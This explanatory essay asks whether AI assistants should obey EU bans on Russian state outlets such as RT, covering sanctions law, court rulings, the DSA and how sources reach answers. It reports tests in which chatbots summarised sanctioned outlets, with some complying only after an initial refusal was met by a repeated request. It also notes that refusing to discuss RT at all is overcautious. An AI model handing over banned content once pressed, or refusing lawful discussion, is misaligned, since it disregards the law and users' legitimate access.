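# Should AI assistants obey national and regional bans on news sources?

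## What a source ban is and where it meets an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and many search the web first. Some governments forbid anyone to distribute certain news outlets on their territory. The European Union has banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state media organisations, since March 2022, and later extended the ban to others. Such a ban becomes relevant to an AI assistant when, for example, a user in Berlin asks it what RT reported today.

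If an assistant fetches RT's front page and summarises it, the company that offers the assistant (the provider) may be distributing an outlet that it is legally barred from distributing. If the assistant declines, the provider has kept an adult from something she asked for by name. The assistant could also answer from a news agency's account of RT's coverage, but only if the provider has built it to do so. If the provider has never considered the matter, the assistant's answer depends on what its search tool returns. The Insider reported that when Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, asked chatbots for news from the sanctioned outlets in June and August 2026, Meta AI refused, while ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied.

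### Source bans and their neighbours

A source ban is a legal prohibition on distributing anything from a named outlet (a "listed outlet"), whatever the item says. The European text, quoted in *The implementation of EU sanctions against RT and Sputnik* (Cabrera Blázquez, 2022), covers "any content" by the outlets in an annex, so it applies to an RT football score as much as to an RT report from the front. It does not cover the same score from Reuters, or a false claim about the war that a private blogger came up with independently, even if RT has made the same claim.

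A content ban prohibits a kind of statement or material, whoever publishes it. Since March 2022, for example, Russia's criminal code has punished public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) note in *TildeOpen LLM*. Chinese chatbots suggest how an assistant behaves when the subject itself is off limits. For RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked three of them about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. None gave any information, and presumably none would have, whichever sources they used.

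A provider applying a source ban must know where a piece of text came from, while one applying a content ban must judge what the text means. Judging meaning is much harder to do consistently and much easier to abuse.

Governments sometimes ban a whole source for breaking a rule about content. On 24 February 2022, Estonia's technical regulator ordered telecoms companies to stop carrying five television channels because they had broadcast a speech by the Russian president that the regulator considered a justification of military aggression. The order covered everything on those channels, including unrelated content such as football scores.

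Three other measures look similar from a distance:

- **A label** leaves the material in place and adds a note about who stands behind it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, has proposed this for chatbots. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in its investigation *Talking points*, recommends that providers either blacklist Russian "state-attributed" sources or label them with their origin and ownership. That category takes in any source that researchers trace to the Russian state, so it is wider than the EU's list. A provider that blacklists all of it is making an editorial choice for the part that no law covers.
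- **A licence withdrawal** takes away an outlet's permission to broadcast. Latvia revoked the licences of two channels in early 2022 after looking into who really owned them. Germany had stopped RT's German channel a month before the EU acted, on the still drier ground that it had never applied for a German licence; the regulators did not consider what it broadcast. Decisions like these bind the broadcaster and the companies that carry its signal. On their face they leave a newspaper free to quote the outlet, and presumably an assistant too.
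- **An asset freeze** forbids anyone to make money or other economic resources available to a listed person or company. It is about funds, yet it can end up working as a source ban. The European Commission argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the media sanctions that content can itself be an economic resource, since it can carry advertising, and that broadcasting the content of a frozen company is therefore prohibited. Estonia's financial intelligence unit had reasoned along these lines in February 2022, when it traced Russia's Channel One to a sanctioned bank. So a provider that checks only the list of banned broadcasters may miss an outlet that appears on the other list.

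### How a source reaches an answer

A listed outlet can get into an assistant's answer by more than one route, and a provider that closes one may leave another open.

The earliest route from a news source to an AI assistant is the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and stores what it learns as numerical weights, with no record of which page it came from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched a widely used collection of such text and found 118 million state media articles. State media made up 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but the share is far larger in some small languages, at 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Outlets under a government's editorial control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last jump in their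 share came mostly because independent broadcasters closed their sites to web crawlers while the controlled outlets stayed open.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state media in training data can change what models write. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in training collections, and further training on that material made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. When they questioned commercial models, prompts in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions than the same prompts in English. This difference is consistent with an effect of training on state media but doesn't prove it for any one product, because Chinese text differs from English text in many other ways. Through training, an answer can lean towards a listed outlet's account even when the assistant hasn't searched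 for, quoted or linked to anything from that outlet.

A provider can act at this stage only before training, by dropping pages according to their web address. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, an openly available model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis and colleagues removed domains that fall under the EU sanctions and describe this as "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". They still found a good deal of pro-war material in what remained, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. This second filter selected by content rather than source, so it could also have removed Russian essays against the war. Filtering before training also affects users outside the EU, because the same weights normally serve users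 everywhere.

The training text ends months before the user asks a question, though, so it cannot include what RT reported today. To find that, the assistant needs retrieval, which means searching the web or a database and reading pages before answering. It turns the question into search queries, an index returns candidate pages, and software copies text from some of them into the model's input. A listed outlet's articles can reach the model this way if the index includes the outlet's site, and they can also appear under another name. ISD's analysts, connecting through several EU countries, asked ChatGPT for lists of Ukrainian war crimes and got back an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website, which a block on RT's own address would not have caught.

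The documents a model retrieves can considerably affect its answers. Li and colleagues gave four models 720 questions about which country a disputed territory belongs to, and varied the documents the models could retrieve. Wikipedia pages brought the answers closer to Wikipedia's account in seven of eight set-ups. State media pushed them away from it in eight of sixteen and brought them closer in two. Answers differed most between languages when a model read only the English-language state media of the country whose language the question was in. The models date from 2024, and agreement with Wikipedia is a rough measure of accuracy on contested borders, but the answers clearly changed with the pages. Retrieval is also where a provider has the most control, because it can drop a domain from the results for users in one country and leave it in for everyone else.

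The provider's standing instructions come next. This text goes into the model's input before every conversation, and users usually do not see it. A provider could write there that the assistant must not draw on listed outlets for users in the EU, but models follow instructions only most of the time. They may also use a banned outlet after reading about the ban. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that three chatbots in RSF's test produced full summaries, sometimes after finding web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Gemini and the French assistant Vibe refused at first but complied when the testers repeated the request. Nobody outside the companies can tell what caused those first refusals, but if the search step had never returned the outlets' pages, repeating the request would not have made them appear.

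The model then writes an answer, which may quote a page, paraphrase it or blend it with others, with or without links. ISD's analysts noted that Gemini did not always link to the sources it mentioned. A provider could tell its assistant never to link to a listed outlet, but on its own this is close to the worst option, because the outlet's account stays in the answer and the reader loses the one clue to where it came from.

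Last, a separate program can check the draft before the user sees it and block or rewrite an answer that contains a listed domain or a long match with a listed outlet's text. Such a filter catches links and copied passages well but paraphrase badly. Filters can also react to the wording of a question instead of the source. Maristany de las Casas credits Gemini with sometimes declining loaded questions about the war with a message about unsafe topics. This seems a poor way to apply a source ban, because it stops a user who wants Reuters on Ukrainian conscription if she phrases the question badly, and it does nothing about an RT link in the answer to a politely worded question.

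### Why an assistant is not a list of links

Search engines have been subject to the EU ban since 2022, but unlike an assistant's answer, a results page keeps its sources separate. Each result shows the outlet's name and web address, so readers can see the source before they click, and a search company can remove RT's results without changing the others.

An assistant rewrites what it reads in its own even tone, removing much of the wording that would have put a reader on her guard. In the collection that Li and colleagues built, a Russian outlet writes that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one writes that Russia "annexed" it. A results page shows each verb beside its publisher, but a summary adopts one of them as its own wording. Combining sources can also make an article seem more credible. In ISD's test, a reposted RT article appeared next to verified sources on the same subject,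 which lent it an authority it would not have had alone. When an answer names no source, neither the user nor a regulator can easily tell whether a listed outlet contributed to it.

Unlike a list of links, an assistant can also tell the Berlin user what RT is claiming, who runs RT and what other reporters found. Whether such a summary still counts as distribution is a hard legal question.

### Law, access and two kinds of neutrality

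Three interests affect the provider's decision. The first is the law of the place where the user is, which the provider cannot waive. The second is the user's access to information. The person in Berlin may believe RT's version of the war, but she could equally be a teacher preparing a class on propaganda, or someone who wants to know what her relatives in Russia are watching. Cabrera Blázquez observes that suspending a broadcaster affects the fundamental freedom of expression and information, although the EU's General Court had already accepted, in a 2017 case about the head of a Russian state news agency, that sanctions over propaganda can be a proportionate limit on free expression.

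The third interest is neutrality, and people who argue about it often mean different things. They may mean source neutrality, which is holding outlets to the same standards, or viewpoint neutrality, which is doing the same for political positions.

State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, gives an idea of what source neutrality requires. It grades state and public media worldwide on their funding, their ownership and governance, and their editorial control. It classifies the BBC as independent, and RT and Al Jazeera as controlled. In 2025 it reclassified the American agency that runs Voice of America as controlled too. By this standard, a provider that distrusts RT because a state controls it would have to treat Voice of America the same way. A source ban names particular outlets for reasons of foreign policy and security, without making this comparison, and a provider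 that obeys one gives up some source neutrality because a law requires it.

An assistant that never uses RT can still be neutral between viewpoints. The Kremlin's position on Crimea is available from official transcripts and any news agency, so the assistant can set it out fairly and test it as it would test Kyiv's. Tilde's topic filter is different. Bergmanis and colleagues defend it by arguing that Russian law suppresses dissent, so Russian web text on the war mostly reflects one permitted opinion. This is a serious argument, but it concerns viewpoints, and a ban on named outlets does not support it. An even spread of sources also doesn't guarantee a good answer. When the four models were given the pooled state media of every country claiming a territory, their answers agreed better across languages but matched Wikipedia least.

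A provider facing the Berlin question therefore has a series of decisions to make, and most of them depend on the one before. An outsider judging the provider can take them in the same order:

1. What does the ban forbid an assistant to do?
2. Should the provider obey it, and would it treat a similar ban from another government the same way?
3. Which users does the ban cover?
4. How can the provider locate those users and filter out the listed outlets?
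5. What should the assistant tell a user whose answer leaves something out?
6. How can anyone test whether all this works?
7. How does the provider keep the rest of the assistant's answers the same in every country?

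## Working out what the European ban forbids an assistant to do

The European ban is one long sentence in a trade sanctions regulation. The EU adopted Regulation 833/2014 in July 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, and most of it restricts dealings in areas such as oil, machine tools and banking. On 1 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added Article 2f, on media. Its first paragraph bars "operators" from broadcasting "any content" by the outlets listed in Annex XV. It also forbids them to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" such a broadcast. The paragraph mentions several means of distribution, including cable, satellite, internet service providers and video-sharing platforms or applications. It doesn't mention AI, so the answer for the user in Berlin depends on whether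 this general wording covers what an assistant does.

### What the ban covers

Within weeks of the ban, the European Commission gave "broadcasting" a much wider meaning than the everyday one, which would not cover a chatbot answering one person in text. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines broadcasting as transmitting, disseminating or distributing any type of content to an audience by any means, and counts news items and short video extracts as content. The Commission treats the means of distribution in Article 2f as examples only, and also applies the ban to search engines, social media, caching services and hosting companies.

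The verbs that follow "broadcast" extend the ban to companies that never show RT to anyone themselves. The Commission considers, for example, that an EU company is barred from selling satellite capacity to a foreign firm that may use it to carry a listed channel outside the EU. By the same logic, a company that sells a web index to AI providers might be contributing to a broadcast when its index returns RT's pages to an assistant with European users. This is an extrapolation that a court would need to confirm.

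The one real limit in the wording is that the content must be *by* a listed outlet. Most of the hard questions about assistants depend on whether text a model has written can still be content by such an outlet.

The European Commission's *Sanctions against individuals, companies and organisations*, a web page last updated on 23 April 2026, lists 26 banned outlets, or 33 if each edition of RT and Sputnik is counted separately. Seven of the 33 are editions of RT. The list also includes the news agency RIA Novosti, the news site Lenta, some obscure web magazines such as Oriental Review, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government newspaper that publishes new Russian laws. A lawyer in Paris with no interest in propaganda could therefore be affected by the ban when asking an assistant for the text of a Russian statute.

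The number does not seem to have changed since. The European Commission's *EU 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), a summary of the measures of 23 July, mentions no new outlets under the broadcasting ban. But the list has grown before. Coimisiún na Meán's *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, a guidance page from the Irish media regulator, records that the EU added eight outlets in February 2025 but that the ban on them did not begin until 9 April. A provider therefore needs a list of banned outlets that includes the date each ban takes effect, and someone to check for changes.

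Even an up-to-date list of names won't be enough, because listed outlets move to new addresses. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), extended the ban to the online content of "mirror" entities. An entity counts as a mirror of a listed outlet if it meets at least two of five criteria:

- substantially identical content or feeds
- continuity of branding, design or user interface
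- overlapping ownership, control or management
- redirection or migration of users from the listed outlet
- continuity of technical infrastructure, such as the same code or domains

Some national regulators publish lists of blocked domains, but the Commission describes these lists as "indicative and non-exhaustive", which leaves the provider to look for further mirrors itself. Software can check some of the criteria, such as identical text or shared code, but establishing who owns a site often takes an investigator.

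A website can repost an RT article without being a mirror. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website that had reposted one. If that article was all the website had copied, it would meet at most one of the criteria for a mirror. But the article is still content by RT, so the original paragraph of Article 2f applies to it wherever it appears.

The asset freeze adds a second list to check. Giannetti (2026), in *Russia*, reports that in April the Council froze the assets of Euromore, which it regards as a Kremlin propaganda outlet, and barred Europeans from dealing with it. Euromore is not on the 26-entry broadcasting list. The Commission considers that content can be an economic resource even when it is given away, because the visibility helps to sell advertising, recordings or concert tickets.

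This theory fits some assistant answers better than others. A link sends readers to the outlet's site, where the outlet can show them adverts. A summary without a link probably earns the outlet nothing, and may even lose it a visit. So a provider could have a decent defence under the asset freeze for an answer that would still be risky under Article 2f. These questions already matter in practice. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had found chatbots citing such material.

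### Who counts as an operator

The regulation does not define "operators", and until July 2026 the Commission took the word to cover only those engaged in a commercial or professional activity. That reading ended after a German criminal case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court* (2026), issued on 2 July in case C-67/25, is known as Traugott Ickeroth, after the pen name of one of the accused.

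Prosecutors in Saarbrücken suspect three people of showing videos from RT's German channel on a blog four times in 2023. Anyone could watch the videos for free. The blog carried an appeal for donations, and two of the accused received €60,038.65 in about sixteen months. The regional court wanted to know whether people can be operators if their only income from a website is donations.

The Court of Justice answered that they can. In everyday language, it reasoned, an operator of media content is anyone "directly or indirectly responsible for making available or transmitting" it to the public. It then noted that most language versions of Article 2f say "operators", while a later article about liquefied gas says "economic operators", which shows that the EU's lawmakers added the adjective when they wanted to limit a rule to businesses. The Court also considered the ban's purpose, which is to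 protect public order and security in the EU from Russian state propaganda and to put pressure on Russia to end the war. If unpaid websites were exempt, they could show RT freely. Donations add to the problem because it is hard to trace who the money comes from and what influence it buys.

One of the accused had argued that a few isolated posts of negligible reach should not count. The Court rejected this too. Nothing in the regulation makes who counts as an operator depend on the extent or duration of a broadcast, and a rule that did would encourage people to cut the content into small pieces.

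The point about profit makes little difference to OpenAI or Google, which are plainly businesses. It matters more to a volunteer who puts an open model with a search tool on a free public website, and who can no longer rely on being an amateur as a defence. The passage about small pieces is a bigger problem for the large providers. An assistant passes on its sources a paragraph at a time, to one user after another, and a provider that says each answer is tiny is making roughly the argument that failed in Luxembourg.

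An assistant's provider chooses the search index, decides which pages the model may read and writes the standing instructions, so it would probably struggle to deny being at least indirectly responsible for the output. Advocate General Norkus, who advised the Court in February, proposed a reading that would have made this even harder to deny. *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of "operator" in Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (Global Sanctions, 2026) summarises his view that operators are those who control, direct or manage the process of broadcasting, and that the term needs a "functional and technologically neutral" reading. His opinion isn't binding, and the judgment contains no such general statement about technology. A bank or newspaper that offers someone else's model through its own chat window may well be an operator alongside the model's maker.

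A provider could still argue that an answer in a private conversation doesn't go "to the public". This argument seems weak, since a search engine also builds each results page for one person and the Commission counts search engines as operators. Anyone who asks the assistant the same question can also get much the same answer. But the Court was dealing with a public blog and had no reason to consider the point. A user who asks about RT and reads the reply would not be an operator, because she makes nothing available to anybody, but she might be one if she pastes the reply into her blog.

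Each member state sets its own penalties. The German Law on Foreign Trade, which the Court cites, provides for three months to five years in prison for breaching an EU ban of this kind, and at least one year if the person acts in a professional capacity. An employee of a provider who decided to let RT through would presumably be acting professionally. The judgment leaves the court in Saarbrücken to decide whether the three bloggers are guilty, but other national courts have to follow the judgment's reading of "operators".

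### What the Commission has told search engines

The closest thing to official instructions for an assistant is an email that predates ChatGPT. On 4 March 2022, three days after the Council adopted the ban, the European Commission (2022) wrote to a group of companies it addressed as "Signatories", presumably those of the EU's code of practice on disinformation. It told them that search companies must keep links to the sites of RT and Sputnik out of results for users located in the EU, along with any of the two outlets' content, including "short textual descriptions" and images.

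The Commission reasoned by analogy with *Google Spain*, the judgment that let people ask Google to remove search results about themselves. The Court of Justice had found that search engines play a decisive part in spreading information, because they lead people to pages they would otherwise never have found. A search engine that kept RT in its index would therefore be facilitating access to RT. An assistant with a search tool also finds pages for the user and then reads them for the user, so if the analogy holds for Google's results, it holds at least as well for ChatGPT's.

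The email also dealt with social media. Platforms must delete posts in which people reproduce RT's content. But the Commission accepted that freedom of speech requires distinguishing RT's content reproduced by someone from that person's own content, and that this distinction can be difficult to draw. It acknowledged the tension with the EU's rule against making platforms monitor everything their users post, and described the departure from that rule as deliberate. The July 2026 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats that operators cannot use that rule as an excuse. The Commission would therefore not accept the defence that an AI company can't check every answer its assistant gives.

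The email and the FAQs have limited authority. The email opens with a disclaimer that it is an informal position and that interpretation belongs to the courts. In *Ickeroth*, the Court of Justice of the European Union called the FAQs a mere working document, found that their limit to commercial and professional activity had no basis in the regulation, and held that they could not change the scope of the ban. The Commission rewrote its answer to match fifteen days later. The accused had hoped to benefit from a narrow answer in the FAQs, but a provider facing a broad one could cite the judgment to argue in court that the Commission has read too much into the text.

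None of these official texts mentions chatbots. Article 2f refers to platforms and applications, the 2022 email to search engines, social media and news organisations, and the FAQs also to caching and hosting services. The extension to mirror sites in April 2026 covers "online content" without specifying who distributes it. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) discusses how people can manipulate chatbots, but the laws it lists as relevant are the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the European Media Freedom Act and a directive on violence against women, not the sanctions regulation. The Commission could have mentioned assistants when it revised its answer about operators in July 2026, by which time hundreds of millions of people were already using them to search the web.

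That omission probably doesn't exempt assistants, because the regulation's list only gives examples. But it means everything below is inferred from rules for other services, and a prosecutor would have to make the same inference before a judge.

### From a link to a plain fact

Giving a direct link is the easiest act to judge. The Commission told search engines to remove links to listed outlets, and an assistant that searches the web and gives a link to rt.com is doing what a search engine does. Indirect links are harder to judge. An assistant may send the user to an encyclopaedia article that lists RT's address, or to a news report that links to an RT video. It would be strange if the ban covered these, since most serious journalism about RT would then be off limits. No court has ruled on links in an assistant's answer, and *Ickeroth* concerned videos that people could watch on the blog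 itself.

If an assistant copies out an RT article, the text is plainly content by RT, whether the user reads it in a chat window or on RT's site. The same is true whether the assistant has just fetched the page or is reproducing a passage word for word from its training data, as models sometimes can. Short quotations are more open to argument. The Commission's position on search results doesn't allow even a line of description, but a line quoted in an answer about Russian propaganda, and attributed to RT, looks more like reporting. No court has had to decide whether an assistant can claim the allowance for reporting.

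Summarising a page that the assistant has just retrieved is the most common act and the hardest to classify. The model writes the summary in its own words but keeps the outlet's selection of facts, their order and usually the slant. The verbs in Article 2f are broad, but some content by RT still has to reach an audience, and it is unclear whether a paraphrase counts as content by RT.

There are good arguments that the ban covers paraphrases of articles from banned outlets. The Commission wants the word "content" read as broadly as possible. The ban is meant to keep Russian state propaganda from the European public, and propaganda can still be quite effective when paraphrased, perhaps more so without its lurid language. The Court has also shown that it dislikes readings that make the ban easy to evade, and rewording an article is now even easier than cutting it into pieces.

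But the Commission itself distinguishes what RT wrote from what someone else writes, which suggests that a paraphrase of RT may not be RT's content. Search snippets are normally copied from the page, so the 2022 email is weak evidence about newly written text. Breaking the ban can lead to prison in Germany, and criminal courts are generally reluctant to read a word broadly to a defendant's disadvantage. Also, if every paraphrase of RT were RT's content, a newspaper that reported what RT had said would be breaking the ban, unless the allowance for reporting covered it.

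In practice, the answer probably depends on how much of the outlet's work the summary replaces. If a user asks for today's news from RT and gets a faithful digest of its front page, she has in effect received RT, and a provider would be unwise to assume a court would disagree. If an assistant reads ten pages about a drone strike, one of them from a listed outlet, and writes three paragraphs of its own, it is much harder to attribute any part of the answer to that outlet. A great deal of ordinary use falls between these two cases, and there is no court judgment to go by.

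Repeating a claim learned in training, without a source, is mostly outside the ban, because Article 2f is about who produced the content. If a model tells a user that Ukraine was about to attack Russia in 2022, it may have learned this from RT, from a speech by the Russian president, or from forum posts, and its weights hold no record of which. The provider ought to care whether the statement is false, but a false statement isn't automatically content by a listed outlet. Bringing it under the ban would require showing a trail from the outlet to the answer, and there usually isn't one unless the model recites a passage.

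Whether a company may train a model on listed outlets is a separate and less settled question. The Latvian company Tilde considered itself legally obliged to remove them from its training data. That view is arguable, since training on RT might "contribute" to later answers that resemble RT's articles. But copying pages onto a company's own servers for training does not yet transmit anything to an audience, and the link between those pages and any later answer is loose. Tilde's caution is understandable, especially for an EU company, but it goes further than anything the Commission has published about Article 2f.

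An assistant is clearly allowed to state facts about a banned outlet. It can say that the Russian state controls RT, that the EU banned it in March 2022, and that journalists have shown a particular RT story to be false. None of this is RT's own content. The EU's institutions themselves publish which outlets they banned and why, and keeping people from finding out about the ban would defeat its purpose. An assistant that refuses to discuss RT at all because of the sanctions has misunderstood the law.

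True facts about a banned outlet need more care when they help a user reach it. If a user asks where she can still watch RT, and the assistant gives her the address of the newest mirror site or explains how to get round her internet provider's block, the answer comes close to enabling or facilitating. Article 12 of the regulation separately forbids taking part "knowingly and intentionally" in getting round its prohibitions. It isn't obvious how a court would apply those words to a model's answer. The knowledge and intention would have to be those of the assistant's provider, and a provider that had known about such answers for months and done nothing would be in a weaker position than one that had never seen any.

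### Whether an assistant can claim to be reporting

Journalists do quote RT, and the Commission lets them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* allow extracts from listed outlets if the purpose is to inform people "objectively and completely" by showing what sort of information those outlets give. This answer, last revised in May 2024, allows more than the 2022 email, which referred to news organisations reporting on the ban and its consequences. Both forbid using the allowance to get round the ban. Under the 2022 version, a news organisation that claims to inform its readers still breaches the ban if its actions have the aim or effect of broadcasting RT.

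A provider could arguably rely on this exception. The question in the FAQs is about journalists acting in good faith, and an AI company is not a journalist, but the FAQ answer also covers the use of extracts by "other operators". If a provider counts as an operator under the ban, it can reasonably claim to be one under the exception too. There is also a sensible argument for judging the use by the answer the reader gets, and an assistant can produce one that a careful journalist would be happy to sign.

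The content of the answer is a greater obstacle than the identity of the provider. The Commission allows extracts that illustrate something. If a user asks how RT has covered a drone strike in Kyiv and how its account compares with others, an assistant can quote a sentence from RT, say who runs RT, and compare the claim with what news agencies and investigators found. The allowance is meant for this kind of use. If a user asks for the five top stories on RT this morning, an assistant that supplies them is standing in for RT's website. The full summaries that The Insider reported from RSF's tests look much more like the second kind of answer. A closing note that RT is a Russian state outlet would improve such an answer, but it would still be a digest of RT.

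Conversations make the distinction harder to maintain. The first user can ask for the rest of the article, then for the next one, and within ten minutes she has read most of RT's coverage in extracts that each looked defensible at the time. A newspaper decides once how much to quote, and an editor can check that decision, but an assistant decides again in every reply. A provider would therefore have to show a court the rules it had built in to stop extracts from accumulating, such as a limit on quotation across a whole conversation.

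*Ickeroth* creates a further difficulty because the allowance has no explicit basis in Article 2f. It appears in the FAQs and an informal email, and the Court has now held that the FAQs cannot alter what the regulation prohibits. Taken literally, this would leave journalists exposed as well, but it is unlikely to go that far because the allowance also rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to give and receive information. The recitals to the 2022 regulation state that the ban is consistent with the Charter, and the Council of the European Union repeated this when it extended the ban to mirror sites. The EU's General Court upheld the ban, but also treated it as a restriction that has to be proportionate. A judge would therefore have to allow some reporting on RT, but it is unsettled how much, and whether AI assistants could do any of it.

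A cautious provider can avoid most of the problem by answering from other outlets' reporting about RT. If Reuters has described what RT is claiming, the assistant can use Reuters, which has already decided how much it can safely quote. This works well for big stories. For smaller stories that no other outlet has covered, the provider has to either rely on an untested exception or leave a gap in the answer.

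### What the Digital Services Act adds for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under a different set of rules by designating it a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on online services, and it places its heaviest duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, by OpenAI's count. The only other VLOSEs are Google Search and Bing.

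The decision settled, at least for the Commission, whether a chatbot is a search engine. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search in principle all websites and returns results "in any format". *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, had argued in February that "any format" includes written answers, though it noted that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI. The Commission agreed, and called ChatGPT a hybrid service.

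OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public security. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, lists other duties, including yearly independent audits and data access for approved researchers. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue. Both give the deadline as the end of December 2026, while the Commission's own page gives it as four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The four months run from the end of August, so the two dates are at most days apart.

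The DSA has no list of forbidden outlets, so its effect on source bans is indirect. But material that EU sanctions law prohibits anyone from distributing is presumably illegal content, so if ChatGPT regularly reproduces material from sanctioned outlets for European users, OpenAI should be assessing that risk and acting to reduce it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and also media pluralism, which the DSA treats as a separate risk. A provider that blocked far more than sanctions law requires, just to be safe, could therefore have to justify this under the DSA.

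It is not clear how much of ChatGPT the Commission's designation decision covers. The Next Web cites Politico's reporting that it largely excludes the chatbot's conversations. But Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions, and that even if it did, the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The dispute hardly matters for an RT article that ChatGPT finds through a web search, because the Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function. It does matter for answers that come only from the model's training, which are also the answers Article 2f covers least.

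The search engine label is also hard to reconcile with the defence, described above, that a summary of RT is ChatGPT's own text. The DSA treats search engines as intermediaries, which pass on what others have published, and a service that writes its own text does something different. But if OpenAI told a sanctions court that ChatGPT only passes on what it finds, it would come close to admitting that it distributes RT's content.

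A single RT summary is unlikely to lead to a fine under the DSA, which concerns whether a company manages its risks as a whole. Member states' authorities investigate and prosecute sanctions breaches under their own laws. They can act before January, and they can pursue assistants other than ChatGPT because Article 2f has no minimum number of users. The ban therefore applies to an assistant with a few thousand European users, even though it has none of the DSA duties of a very large search engine.

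## Weighing the arguments for and against obeying the ban

Fear of penalties is a weak reason to obey the EU ban, because enforcement has been patchy and a provider might reasonably expect to get away with breaking it. It therefore matters whether a provider ought to obey even when nobody is checking. Obeying this ban is fairly easy to justify, since elected governments adopted it and the EU's courts can annul it.

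### Why a provider might obey willingly

Most people in a democracy accept that they should follow laws they dislike, as long as the lawmakers had the power to pass them and a court can strike them down, and it is hard to see why a company should be held to less. The ministers who unanimously adopted the ban answer to voters at home. If a provider's executives ignore it because they believe adults should be free to read RT, they are overriding 27 governments on behalf of users who never elected them. Even people who dislike the ban should be uneasy about that, because the next law the company ignores might be one they care about, such as a privacy law.

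A provider that disagrees with the ban can say so publicly, lobby against it or challenge it in court. Quietly leaving RT in the search results is a poor form of protest, because outsiders can't tell whether the provider is objecting or has just neglected to comply.

Another argument for obeying the ban is fairness. Google has to keep RT out of its results for EU users, and internet providers have to block RT's sites at their own expense. If assistants could still summarise RT, they would have a small advantage over the search engines they compete with, and readers could get round the ban by switching products. This argument is strongest for assistants that search the web and has little force for answers that come from training alone, which Article 2f mostly doesn't cover.

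The last argument for obeying the ban is the Council's own, that Russian state propaganda threatens the EU's security. The strength of this argument depends on whether the ban reduces that threat, which is an empirical question.

### How the ban survived in court

The duty to follow a law that courts can review is only as strong as the review. RT France, a French company that ran a television channel and a website, was the first to challenge the ban in court. Its only shareholder was a Russian association that got almost all its money from the Russian state. In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), fifteen judges of the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the challenge less than five months after the ban began.

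The judges accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of expression. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such an interference is lawful only if it passes four tests:

1. A law provides for it, and those affected could reasonably foresee the consequences.
2. It leaves the essence of the freedom intact.
3. It serves an objective of general interest that the EU recognises.
4. It is proportionate, meaning that it suits the objective, no milder measure would work as well, and the harm it does is not excessive for what it achieves.

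The judges relied heavily on the ban being temporary and reversible when they found that it respected the essence of freedom of expression. It was due to expire on 31 July 2022, and the Council could extend it only while both the war and the propaganda against the EU by Russia and its outlets continued. RT France could also carry on with research and interviews in the EU and broadcast elsewhere. The argument that the ban was temporary is weaker now that it is in its fifth year.

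Proportionality took up far more of the judgment. The Council first had to show that the Russian leadership controlled RT France and that the channel had spread propaganda for the war. As evidence of control, it quoted the RT group's own editor-in-chief, who had described the group as an "information arm" for use in wartime. To assess the propaganda claim, the judges reviewed the channel's programmes from 24 to 27 February 2022. Many guests called the invasion defensive, and the presenters rarely challenged them. RT France replied that it had aired other opinions too, and that the French regulator had never punished it. The judges found that a few dissenting guests didn't restore the balance. All of the Council's evidence was public, so anyone could check it, whereas governments often ask for deference on security because they have seen secret material.

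The judges were more lenient about whether the ban would work. They gave the Council "broad discretion" and asked only whether it could validly take the view that the ban would protect public order. They did not require any measurement of RT's effect on its audience. They also quickly rejected the milder alternatives, finding that a ban on particular content would have been "practically impossible" to apply to a rolling news channel and that a warning banner would have had "limited effectiveness".

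Both answers apply less well to an assistant than to a television channel. An assistant handles text one article at a time, so it can name the source beside each claim and add what other reporters found, which a banner can't do during a live broadcast. A provider could therefore argue that a well-labelled summary is a milder measure that works. But the judges also accepted a second objective, which was to put pressure on the Russian government to end the war, and a labelled summary of RT does not do that.

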